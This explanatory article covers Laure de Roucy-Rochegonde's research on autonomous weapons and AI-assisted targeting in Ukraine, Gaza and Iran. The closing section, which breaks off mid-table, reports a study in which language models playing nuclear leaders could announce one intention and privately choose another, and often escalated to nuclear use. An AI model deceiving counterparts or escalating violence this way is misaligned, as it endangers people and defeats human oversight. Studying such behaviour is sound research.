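# Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde on AI, autonomous weapons and the future of warfare

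## Who is Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, and what does she call an autonomous weapon?

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde is a French political scientist who studies the military uses of artificial intelligence and states' efforts to regulate them. Since February 2024 she has directed the Center for Geopolitics of Technology at Ifri, the French Institute of International Relations, a think tank in Paris. Much of her work concerns lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS, or SALA in French), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call them "killer robots". States have not yet written any international rule for such weapons. Loupia (2026) reported in *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* that in November 2026 the 128 members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for talks on them, agreed only to prepare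 a text by 2028.

Diplomats, engineers and officers mean different things by "autonomous", and the definition they agree on will determine which weapons a ban could cover. De Roucy-Rochegonde defines the term narrowly.

### Career

She took a bachelor's degree and then a master's in public policy at Sciences Po, the Paris university best known for political science. She spent a year of her bachelor's in the War Studies department of King's College London. After her master's, she worked as a junior editor at the consultancy Roland Berger, then moved to Ifri's Security Studies Center, where she worked on military technology and arms control.

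The date of that move is uncertain. According to an older Ifri biography and the author's note in her 2022 study, she joined the Center in 2019. Ifri's current biography lists her as a researcher there from March 2020. She may have started in a junior post and become a researcher some months later, but neither biography mentions this.

While at Ifri, she wrote a doctorate in political science at CERI, the international research centre that Sciences Po runs with the CNRS, France's national research organisation. Her work at Ifri in those years covered LAWS regulation and arms-control negotiations, so her thesis may have been on the same subject. Ifri gives no title, date or supervisor for it, and no thesis record has come to light that shows its question, method or findings.

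She remains an associate researcher at CERI and teaches the ethics of war and arms control at Sciences Po and the University of Paris 2 Panthéon-Assas. Until about 2022 she published as Laure de Rochegonde. Cairn.info, a portal for French-language journals, lists her early book reviews under that name, including those of Kenneth Payne's *I, Warbot* and Frank Pasquale's *New Laws of Robotics*. Her later publications include work on the electricity demand of data centres and on European defence start-ups. In September 2026 she discussed whether AI changes the nature of war (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026).

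### The 2024 book

In 2024, Presses universitaires de France published her 342-page book, *La guerre à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle* ("War in the Age of Artificial Intelligence"), subtitled "when machines take up arms". A summary in the French defence ministry's library catalogue starts from the prospect of military robots "capable of resorting to force of their own accord", then lists several questions. Can people fully control weapons whose purpose is to keep people out of danger? How do these weapons affect their users, the adversaries who face them, and the relationship between attacker and attacked? Do they alter relations between states, or the bond between a state and its citizens? Are they compatible with the law of war?

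These questions come without answers, so the summary doesn't show what the book argues or how it relates to the thesis. No reviews or interviews that might fill the gap were found, so the book's reception is also unknown. The summary's phrase "of their own accord" seems to conflict with her earlier work, in which she treats the idea of a self-willed weapon as a misunderstanding. But publishers often write such summaries, so the phrase is weak evidence that she changed her mind.

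### Heteronomous weapons

The earlier work, *Deus ex machina* (de Rochegonde, 2022), is a May 2022 study of the growing autonomy of weapon systems. It begins with a killing that the press misreported. On 27 November 2020, news media around the world announced that an Israeli "killer robot" had shot Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist they described as the father of Iran's nuclear programme. Investigation later showed that a human operator had fired the machine gun by remote control. AI improved the aim by compensating for the delay in the video feed, the speed of Fakhrizadeh's car and the recoil of the gun. De Rochegonde calls the case emblematic of the whole debate.

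Writers on the subject commonly sort weapons by the human's place in the "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as with a remotely piloted drone. With a human on the loop, the weapon acts alone while a person watches and can take back control at any moment. With the human out of the loop, no human control remains. De Rochegonde rejects the common view that these are three levels of autonomy, arguing that a weapon with a human in or on the loop is not autonomous at all. The Greek *autonomos* describes an agent that lives by its own law. A weapon that needs a person's approval, or that a person can override, takes its law from somebody else, which makes it heteronomous. She draws on Patrick Bezombes, who discussed the semantics of military robots in the *Revue Défense Nationale* in 2018.

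She also reproduces a finer scale by Thierry Berthier, a researcher at the French military academy of Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan. She takes it from a 2020 report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. The last column of this table applies her rule to Berthier's six levels.

| Level | Who picks the target | What happens at the moment of firing | Human's place | By her rule |
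|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Operator | Operator fires by remote control | In the loop | Heteronomous |
| L1 | Operator, through a linked gunsight | System fires if and only if the operator fires at the same target | In the loop | Heteronomous |
| L2 | Operator, from objects the system suggests | System fires after a person authorises it | In the loop | Heteronomous |
| L3 | System proposes a target | System fires after a person authorises it | In the loop | Heteronomous |
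| L4 | System | System fires; a supervisor can switch it off | On the loop | Heteronomous |
| L5 | System | System fires; nobody can stop it short of destroying it | Out of the loop | Autonomous |

Only the top level counts as autonomous. She also cites a draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization that has seven levels, and she likewise regards the first six as heteronomous.

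Her rule is most open to dispute at L4, where a supervisor may intervene but does not have to. Two years earlier, in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS) in War and Laws of War*, de Rochegonde (2020) had quoted the US Defense Department's 2012 definition of LAWS, which covers a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further human intervention. An L4 weapon meets that definition, but she classes it as heteronomous. The disagreement is over whether the power to stop an attack amounts to control over it.

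Her own military case for autonomy makes that power look fragile. She writes that remotely operated drones are vulnerable to jamming, and that autonomous functions let a weapon continue its mission after losing contact with its operator. But an L4 weapon that has lost contact has no supervisor, so it behaves as an L5 weapon until the jamming ends. She adds that future combat may move so fast that commanders will have to delegate some reactions to machines. A supervisor who cannot react in time is in much the same position as one who has lost contact with the weapon.

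### The continuum and the obstacle

French doctrine grades the autonomy of each of a weapon's functions separately: navigation, observation, analysis of the situation, aiming, support for the decision to fire, and the decision to fire itself. An armed drone might fly its own route, scan the ground, flag vehicles and aim at one of them, then wait for a person to release the shot. It would score high on almost every function and zero on the decision to fire. We can say definitely which of its functions run without a human, but not whether the drone as a whole is autonomous. This is why Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde places automation and autonomy on a continuum, on which a weapon can move up in one function without moving in another.

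The French call such mixed weapons SALIA, meaning lethal weapon systems that include autonomous functions but stay under human control. A student report from EGE, the School of Economic Warfare in Paris, traces the distinction between SALA and SALIA to a 2021 opinion of the French defence ethics committee. In *Deus ex machina*, de Roucy-Rochegonde uses nearly the same phrase, "weapon systems integrating autonomy", for the equipment she thinks armies need.

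To distinguish automation from autonomy, she uses the example of a machine that travels alone between two points. Suppose an army programs a supply vehicle with a route from a depot to a forward post. If the vehicle can only follow that route, it is automated, because it gives a fixed response in a setting its programmers foresaw. If a tree falls across the track, it will stop or hit the tree. A vehicle that can steer round the tree and rejoin the route, or work out another way to the post, is autonomous in the engineers' sense, even though the army chose its destination.

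Following Catherine Tessier, a researcher at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, she points out that both vehicles use the same kind of technology, computer programming, but differ in the functions the programmers wrote. Each function must meet a precise specification, which in her view prevents a loss of control.

She describes weapons in the same terms. Officers she interviewed insisted that commanders would always keep the authority to select, rank and validate targets. The weapon gains some latitude only after a commander has authorised an engagement. It may then choose one target over another within a predetermined group, and choose the point of impact. As in the example of the detour round the tree, the machine chooses the means for a task that people have set. How reassuring this is depends on how the group is defined. A list of particular objects leaves the machine little choice,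 but if the group is a category, such as armoured vehicles within a certain area, the software does much of the selecting when it recognises what belongs to that category. The interviews are also better evidence of what officers would accept than of how a weapon will perform.

The study thus contains two tests of autonomy, which can give opposite results. The loop test concerns whether a person can approve or stop the attack, and the obstacle test concerns whether the machine can cope with something its programmed route did not allow for. A drone that plans its own detours but waits for permission to fire has autonomous navigation by the obstacle test but is heteronomous by the loop test. A fixed gun that shoots at anything crossing a line, with nobody on watch, is autonomous by the loop test but not by the obstacle test.

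De Roucy-Rochegonde classes the SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung Techwin developed and South Korea deployed in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, as highly automated rather than autonomous. She says it can spot targets and open fire by itself, although South Korea has never used it that way. Her classification rests partly on the gun's inability to move by itself or adapt to a new environment. This is a sound use of the robotics term, but a person crossing the zone is affected by whether a soldier has to approve the shot, not by whether the gun can move.

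### "Neither desired nor possible"

Under this strict definition of autonomy, she could conclude in 2022 that developing weapons with the human entirely out of the loop was "neither desired nor possible at this time". In France, Jeangène Vilmer (2014) had already written in *Terminator Ethics* that no weapon system wholly escaped human intervention.

She again relies on the officers to support the claim that nobody wanted such weapons. No military commander, she writes, would agree to lose control over a machine or the objectives it pursues. To support the claim that nobody could build them, she cites the limits of deep learning, in which software learns patterns from large amounts of data. Researchers could not prove that a deep-learning program would have the properties its designers wanted, nor could they explain its reasoning. Its success rate at recognising shapes was too low for use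 in a weapon, and armies lacked the data to train it properly. Specialists therefore judged learning during a mission too uncertain for a weapon's critical functions.

The study is less definite than the slogan. Its introduction rules out fully autonomous weapons for the near future, yet its summary lists LAWS among the "game changers" that "could soon arrive on the battlefield". She also describes an arms race in autonomy between the United States, China and Russia, which is hard to reconcile with a general lack of desire for such weapons. Her technical judgement was always going to become outdated sooner than her definition. By November 2026, Numerama's *Robots tueurs autonomes* (2026), an article from *The Conversation*, described autonomy as already present at every stage of an attack, from observation through identification and selection to the strike. That does not refute her, since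 a weapon may have autonomy at every stage and still have a supervisor, but it does show that warfare can change a great deal without any weapon meeting her definition.

### What a narrow definition leaves out

A ban on LAWS that followed her rule would cover only L5. According to the entry for AUTONORMS, an EU-funded project on autonomous weapons and international norms, in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, more than 130 systems already in use can track targets autonomously. Tracking is only one function, so this is not a count of LAWS, and the ban would not cover any of these systems that has a person in or on the loop. Nor would it cover AI decision support, software that analyses data and proposes targets for a human to approve, even where the human approves in seconds. De Rochegonde acknowledges that decision support and intelligence systems contribute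 to lethal effects, but chooses to concentrate on the weapons themselves.

She wants a tight definition because, she argues, disputes over the word "autonomy" hold back the development, classification and regulation of these weapons. Diplomats who misunderstand the technology may also obstruct useful research. She mentions the 2019 agreement on the European Defence Fund, which excluded autonomous weapons from funding as a matter of principle. If "autonomous" covered every weapon with a self-steering function, such an exclusion would apply to much of what European armies want to buy.

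The definition also suits French policy. In April 2019 Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, promised that "Terminator will not parade on July 14", the day of the annual military parade in Paris. If LAWS are machines that no commander wants and no engineer can build, France gives up little by renouncing them and remains free to pursue any weapon with less autonomy, as the study recommends. Ifri produced the study under a research contract that the staffs of the three French armed services oversee. The opinions are the author's own, but she wrote for readers who had an interest in keeping partial autonomy acceptable.

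Other French writers use the same terms but draw different conclusions. FMES (2025), a strategic studies foundation in Toulon, thinks the debate focuses too much on LAWS and should extend to other systems. The student report from EGE keeps the narrow category but proposes rules for weapons with less autonomy. Every SALIA would have to keep a reliable record of the decisions it made or helped to make, so that a court or an inquiry could reconstruct them after a suspected violation of the law of war. Such rules make a narrow definition of LAWS much easier to defend, because without them a weapon could be exempt from the ban just for having an off switch, even if its supervisor has no time to use it.

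## What does she conclude from the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran?

De Roucy-Rochegonde draws conclusions about these wars in two articles for Ifri's journal, *Politique étrangère*. She wrote the first with Amélie Férey, who coordinates Ifri's defence research laboratory. In *De l'Ukraine à Gaza*, Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2024) compare how a weaker and a stronger army use the same technology. Ukraine uses AI to make up for Russia's greater numbers, while Israel uses it to reinforce its superiority over Hamas. The two researchers conclude that AI has not made the fighting cleaner in either war, but lets an army target more people, faster and more cheaply, "with the appearance of a rational justification".

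Her second article, from 2026, adds the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Much of the evidence in both articles comes from anonymous officers, governments at war, or companies that sell weapons and software. Some of her figures also look different when checked against their sources.

### Ukraine: drones, data and companies

Ukraine relies on drones because it has fewer soldiers and weapons than Russia. A pilot normally steers a drone using the video it sends back over a radio link, which a jammer can cut by overwhelming the signal with noise. If the drone has onboard AI, the pilot might mark a vehicle on the screen, and when the link fails, the software keeps recognising the vehicle in the camera image and steers towards it. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, the journalist Craig Smith describes drones of this kind, which need a person to choose the target but can navigate,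 keep going under jamming and complete the strike alone.

Drones also collect far more footage than people can watch. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde cite a CIA estimate that it would take 24 years to view everything American drones recorded over Afghanistan and Iraq in 2009 alone. In Ukraine, deep-learning software combines drone video with satellite images, photographs from the ground and social-media posts. If a Russian soldier posts a picture of himself beside a gun, software can find the location by matching the buildings behind him to a satellite image, then search recent drone video for the gun. An analyst receives a possible target instead of hours of footage. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde give no hit rates or other measure of how much difference the software makes.

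American companies supplied much of this technology. Alex Karp, the head of the data-analysis firm Palantir, went to Kyiv in June 2022 to offer his company's services for free, and Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Starlink followed. One result was Skykit, a portable intelligence centre that uses Palantir software to analyse satellite images and draw up strike plans, which a unit can carry out without contacting its chain of command. Officers in de Roucy-Rochegonde's 2022 study had insisted that commanders would always keep authority over targets, but with Skykit the human who decides may be much more junior.

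The companies gained a good deal in return, according to Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde. Palantir and the facial-recognition firm Clearview AI, both under suspicion over mass surveillance, repaired their reputations. They and others obtained battlefield data, which developers of military AI had lacked, and could improve their models as reports came in from the front. They could also advertise their products as tested in Ukraine, as sellers did at the Eurosatory arms fair in June 2024. Christophe Wasinski goes further in *L'imaginaire « start-up » de la guerre* (2025), a report for the Brussels peace research group GRIP. He argues that economic interests drive the spread of military AI, and that the technology could make force more acceptable even if it works less well than the industry claims.

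This help complicates the idea that AI is a weapon of the weak. Ukraine could offset its disadvantage partly because some of the world's richest technology companies chose to support it. Hamas had no such backers, and de Roucy-Rochegonde herself notes that Iran could not respond in kind to an AI-assisted campaign against it in 2026. Access to the technology seems to matter more than any advantage AI itself gives the weaker side.

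Her 2026 article opens with two more dramatic claims about Ukraine. One, which she takes from a report in *Le Figaro*, is President Volodymyr Zelensky's announcement on 13 April 2026 that his army had captured an enemy position with robots and drones alone, "for the first time in history". The claim comes from a government at war, and the absence of soldiers does not mean the machines operated without human control. If operators steered the robots remotely, every machine in the assault was heteronomous by her rule.

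The other claim is about autonomy in her strict sense. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told *New Scientist* that fully autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers in a test two years earlier. De Roucy-Rochegonde places the test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to Smith, the drones switched to a mode that searched for targets inside a defined area. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Nobody could call the drones back, which puts them at the top level of Berthier's scale. A weapon that behaves as he describes could not spare a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender.

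If he is right, a company had built such a weapon and somebody had agreed to use it only two years after she judged it "neither desired nor possible". But the account rests on the manufacturer's word. The drones sent back no video, and AVBrief reports that his company has not repeated the trial. Ars Technica's report, *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), qualifies the claim with "if true", and Smith writes "if accurate". De Roucy-Rochegonde calls both events technical feats without any such caveat.

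### Gaza: three systems and three errors

Israel had invested in military AI for years before the war that began in October 2023. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde describe three programs that help choose whom or what to bomb.

- **Habsora** identifies buildings that militants may be using, for instance to launch rockets, train or store weapons. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory", as The Conversation reported.
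- **Lavender** estimates how likely it is that a given resident of Gaza belongs to an armed group. It compares the person's communications with those of known members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, looking at such things as frequent changes of phone number.
- **Where's Daddy?** tracks people already marked as targets and alerts officers when they return home, where their families may be with them.

The authors think the Israeli army made at least three kinds of error with these tools. The army started with poor data. Members of Hamas change phones often, but so do journalists and human-rights activists, and people displaced by the bombing were calling their families on whatever phones they found. Lavender could wrongly flag any of them as a militant. It flagged some people only because they shared a name with a known militant or belonged to the same WhatsApp group. Human Rights Watch (2024) later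 also found that four digital tools in use in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

Officers then trusted the output too much, an instance of automation bias. Under heavy pressure to strike hard and fast after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, they cut human checks to a minimum. The authors write that an officer spent twenty seconds verifying a person Lavender had flagged, although the system had an error rate of 10%.

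One officer would need a little over five and a half hours to check 1,000 names at twenty seconds each. About 100 of the names are wrong, and if the review catches none of them, all 100 go forward for attack. That assumption has some basis. In the excerpt that Longreads (2024) published from the original investigation, the officer who gave the twenty-second figure said the check was only to make sure the target was male, which would not have helped a man whom Lavender had wrongly flagged. At ten minutes a name, the same list would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

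Both numbers come from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The twenty seconds is one officer's account of their own usual practice. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde first present it as the general rule, but later quote Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, who says "in some cases". The 10% comes from a check of Lavender's accuracy. According to Ynetnews, the sources said that the intelligence unit had found 90% of a random sample of the system's predictions correct, and that the army had then approved it for extensive use. The 10% is therefore the army's own estimate, reported second-hand, and it would hold for later names only if they resembled the sample.

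The third error concerned the rules for attack. International humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The authors say that AI made a targeting doctrine look rational when it was already suspect by this standard, because it tolerated so much "collateral damage". The same anonymous officers said that 15 to 20 civilian deaths were permitted for every junior Hamas operative, according to Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024).

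The Israeli military disputes nearly all of this. It told *The Guardian* that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It said it used no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It also said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh civilian harm for each strike rather than by category. It rejected outright the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

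Part of the reply doesn't address the allegation, because a directive could have ordered analysts to check and they could still have barely done so, as the testimony says. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether Lavender predicts membership. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says that nobody can fully test the claims unless the IDF opens its systems, but judges from the available evidence that the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

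If the officers' testimony is right, human policy did more harm than mistaken identity. For 1,000 junior operatives, the reported allowance would let the army kill 15,000 to 20,000 bystanders without breaking its own rule. That is a ceiling, not an estimate of deaths, but it is far larger than the 100 wrong names, and a perfectly accurate Lavender would not have lowered it. People also decided to cut back on checks and to strike homes. The software increased the number of targets. Democracy Now! put the number of Palestinians on the list at up to 37,000. Without such a tool, the army would have struggled to name so many junior operatives, so the allowance would have applied far less often. This fits the authors' view that AI made an existing policy faster and larger, though "error" is an odd word for the third item on their list, since commanders chose to set a high limit on civilian deaths.

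### Iran: Maven and the pace of the strikes

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. De Roucy-Rochegonde writes that they struck more than 900 targets in twelve hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and killed fourteen of the regime's fifteen highest dignitaries.

Maven is Palantir's targeting software for the US military. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, then identifies the unit best placed to hit a target and proposes a route and munitions. The Pentagon's AI chief explained this process at a Palantir conference, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven can also suggest targets, and it uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are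 to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writes that Maven cuts hours or days of planning to minutes.

She gives no source for the 900, and its origin is unclear. Other counts are of a similar size. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson (2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

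Nine hundred targets in twelve hours is one every 48 seconds, though officers may have spent longer than that on each. Albergotti's sources, who are former officials and people familiar with the campaign, say that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of fixed targets compiled over decades, and that reviewers look at them again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Much of the deciding could therefore have been done slowly before the opening wave, so the figure is better evidence of how quickly the two armies could carry out attacks than of how little thought went into them.

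The pace did not bring victory either. O'Connor reports that nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### The Minab school

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. De Roucy-Rochegonde writes that 168 people died, most of them schoolgirls, and again gives no source. The figure of 168 comes from the Iranian authorities, and Amnesty International repeats it in *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) but says it could not corroborate it. Amnesty also cites an Iranian judicial news agency that counted 66 boys and 54 girls among the dead, which would make girls about a third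 of the victims. In September 2026, shortly after her article, a UN fact-finding mission put the toll at 157, including 123 children, as Shalev reported in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime.

She attributes the strike on the school to obsolete intelligence "that no AI program had identified as such", and sees it as a case of people trusting the machine instead of checking reality. She credits this explanation to Amnesty International, but Amnesty wrote only that the school "may have been targeted" on outdated intelligence, and made no claim in its research paper about what any AI program detected or missed.

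Journalists have since pieced together much of the sequence of events, mostly from unnamed officials. The school building was once inside a Revolutionary Guards compound, but satellite images show that by 2016 it had its own gates and new walls separated it from the compound. An American analyst noticed changes at the site years before the war, but the note did not get through because the military's systems were not connected, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder. The New York Times (2026) found that the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still labelled the school a military target when the file reached Central Command. Three sources told CNN that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

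Maven appears only late in this sequence. In October 2026 Bloomberg reported that Maven had included the site among its recommendations for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted those recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm, whose numbers the Pentagon had cut, did not assess the school. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises these findings, which also come from unnamed people.

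In March, Albergotti's sources had blamed human analysts, and Just Security noted that officials thought an error by an AI targeting system unlikely. Bloomberg's account is compatible with this, because Maven passed on a false label that people had failed to correct, rather than itself mistaking a school for a barracks. Some of its users then took the recommendation as confirmation. The US military had made such a mistake without Maven in 1999, when, as Wasinski recalls, it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on the basis of information from the CIA and killed three people.

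So the original error was human, and AI probably made it harder to catch. When de Roucy-Rochegonde wrote that people trusted AI too much, there was little public evidence for it. Bloomberg's report has since provided some evidence that the staff relied too much on one program. Albergotti also points out that software for comparing satellite images could have saved the school by revealing the new walls and entrance, but that nobody knows whether a reviewer asked for such a comparison.

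The American government has not settled the matter. President Trump at first suggested that "Iran or somebody else" was responsible, and the Pentagon would neither confirm nor deny that AI had played a part, as Futurism reported. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded that the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, but by late October the Pentagon had not published the inquiry's findings. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That could catch the next outdated label, provided that officers still check the intelligence themselves after the AI approves it.

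## Does she think humans still control these weapons, and does AI change the nature of war?

De Roucy-Rochegonde thinks that people still formally decide whom to strike, but that their control may soon amount to little more than a veto. From this she argues, in her September 2026 article, that AI changes the nature of war because it changes the people who fight. There is good evidence for the first claim in cases where armies have rushed their checks. The second claim is harder to defend, partly because of how she defines the nature of war.

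### What is left of the human decision

In 2022, de Roucy-Rochegonde called a weapon heteronomous, or governed from outside, if a person had the power to approve or stop its attacks. Two years later, she and Férey concluded from Ukraine and Gaza that having a human in the loop does not guarantee meaningful control, which requires a person to understand a use of force and be able to direct it. Her focus had shifted from a person's authority over a strike to their practical ability to control it in the moments before it happens.

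Officers often have too little time for each decision because operations are speeding up. Her main example is the seconds-long checks on the names Lavender produced. Sensors also send in more data than anyone has time to absorb, so the operator risks "drowning" in it instead of making better decisions.

The models are also opaque, and a longer review would not change that. An officer may know that a recommendation draws on satellite images, drone video and intercepted calls without knowing which of these led the software to pick a particular man. The designers often can't explain it either, so the officer can't check the software's reasoning step by step.

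This encourages automation bias, in which officers who assume the software has done calculations no human could do tend to endorse its result. Meron Rapoport, whose publication investigated Lavender, said the soldiers doing the checking felt they simply had to confirm the machine's choice.

The last cause she gives is the loss of skills. De Roucy-Rochegonde argues that when people hand memory, navigation or arithmetic to a machine, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, their own abilities decline. She cites research in which regular GPS users relied less on the hippocampus, a brain region central to spatial memory, but she offers no comparable study of soldiers. An analyst who has never built a target file by hand may well be worse at spotting a bad one, but the GPS research can't establish that.

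Together, these causes leave the human with what she calls "residual" control, in practice "a simple right of veto". Some of them are easier to remedy than her account suggests. Commanders can order longer reviews or accept fewer targets. Opacity also matters less when the reviewer has independent evidence. Nobody needed to understand how Maven worked to see in a recent satellite image that the school in Minab had its own gates. The usefulness of a veto depends on how much time and information the reviewer has, and armies decide how much of each to provide.

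### Who answers for a wrongful strike

If nobody really controls an attack, it may be unfair to blame anybody for it. De Roucy-Rochegonde takes this idea from the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers could not foresee what it would do once it had learned from experience, the commander who sent it could not control its choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible, a problem known as the responsibility gap.

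She applies the argument to Minab, asking whether responsibility for the deaths lies with the operator who authorised the strike, the algorithm that proposed it, the engineer who trained the model, or the supplier of the outdated information. She thinks the law of war faces a void here more than a dilution of responsibility, because the only "agent" that selected the target cannot stand trial.

Minab is a poor example of a responsibility void. According to journalists, several people could have caught the error before Maven recommended the site, so the case looks more like the dilution of responsibility she sets aside. The Ukrainian test of drones that attacked everything they found doesn't fit Sparrow's argument well either, because anyone who launched such a weapon knew what it would do. Responsibility is hardest to assign when a weapon usually chooses correctly and then fails in a way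 nobody could have predicted.

Lawyers can reply that states and commanders remain responsible whatever the machine does. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces, whether an officer or a program picked the target. International criminal law can also hold commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent them.

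The rule on states closes much of the gap. The rule on commanders closes less of it because it applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and most war crimes require intent or knowledge. An officer who approved a false target in good faith may not have committed one. A state can therefore owe reparations for a strike even if no court could convict anyone for it. This was possible before AI, as in the Belgrade embassy bombing, but AI may make such cases more common because more people can say that they trusted the system.

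### The case for continuity

Her 2026 article relies on a distinction from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, between war's nature, which does not change, and its character, the forms it takes in a given age, which changes all the time. As she presents his account, war is by nature an act of violence that continues politics by other means, amid "friction", the resistance that any plan meets in reality. It also always combines the passions of the people, the reason of political leaders, and the "free activity of the soul", in which a commander seizes opportunities amid chance.

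She first makes a good case against her own conclusion, pointing out how much current wars resemble earlier ones. A soldier from the Somme would recognise the war in Ukraine, where armies fight over trenches metre by metre. Drones now make the ground between the lines deadly, as machine guns and artillery did in 1916. The bombing of cities in the Middle East recalls the bombing of Dresden and Tokyo. Armies have also long wanted to see the whole battlefield and strike first, and once hoped that the field telegraph, aerial reconnaissance and radar would let them do it.

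Fighters have also been moving away from their targets for centuries. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council tried to ban the crossbow as hateful to God, and gunpowder, aircraft and missiles later increased the distance. Strategists call the largest of these shifts "revolutions in military affairs". Each led to predictions that proved wrong. People expected the machine gun to end offensives, aircraft to make ground troops unnecessary, and nuclear weapons to abolish war. Those who see continuity add that AI helps collect and rank information but has no part in the political choice to use force.

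De Roucy-Rochegonde objects that this argument depends on technology being neutral, only a better means to the same end. She thinks technology also changes the aims of combat and the people who take part in it.

### New actors, absent bodies and faster wars

The best-documented change is in who takes part in war. States used to define what they needed, arms makers built it, and armies used it. In Ukraine, software companies work much closer to the fighting. Swarmer, a start-up whose AI-coordinated drone swarms have been at the front since spring 2024, develops in months what a traditional arms programme would need a decade to produce. De Roucy-Rochegonde argues that the advantage now goes to whoever innovates fastest rather than whoever has the largest stockpile. States also come to depend on suppliers who may refuse them, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. She asks what happens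 to the idea of war as a continuation of a state's policy when the state needs a company's consent to use its own means.

Armed groups are the other new actors. She writes that only ten had access to armed drones in 2010, whereas 469 used them in attacks in 2025, 58 of them for the first time. But the 469 figure covers five years. ACLED, an organisation that records armed conflicts, counts 469 groups, including gangs and cartels, that had used drones in attacks at least once in the past five years. Drones have clearly spread, but they don't necessarily contain AI, so the count can't support her statement that the proliferation of AI-boosted weapons "escapes all control". Her other example is more relevant. A Cambridge research programme reported in July 2026 that Boko Haram used AI systematically, for tasks from propaganda to making explosives.

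The next break she describes is combat that puts no human at physical risk. She quotes a Russian research director who expected robots to replace soldiers gradually, and Mark Milley, formerly the most senior US military officer, who predicted in 2024 that robots would make up 25 to 30% of US forces by 2039. France plans to have its first robotic combat unit by summer 2027, with about fifteen ground robots and sixty drones. Clausewitz compared war to a duel between two wills, and she doubts that the comparison holds if neither side is exposed to danger. However, these examples are mostly forecasts and plans, and by her own account the war in Ukraine still puts many people at risk, since drones threaten anyone near the front.

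The most alarming change is speed. No recent war has pitted two sides with equally good AI against each other, so she imagines one. One side's system detects a movement and responds, the other side's system treats the response as a threat, and the exchange accelerates. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had days to write to each other, hesitate and back down. Their successors might have minutes or seconds, and whichever side paused to consult a human would be at a disadvantage.

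### The simulated nuclear crises

De Roucy-Rochegonde says this prospect is "no longer entirely speculative", and cites an experiment at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

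On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. They chose from thirty options, described in words without numbers, that ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack on cities. Territory then shifted towards the side that had escalated more, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level moves carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that escalated the action beyond what the model had chosen.

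Her three figures match the main text of the paper, but each needs some explanation.

| Her figure | What Payne counted | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use in 95% of games | Games with an action at or above "limited nuclear use" | That range also includes threats against cities |
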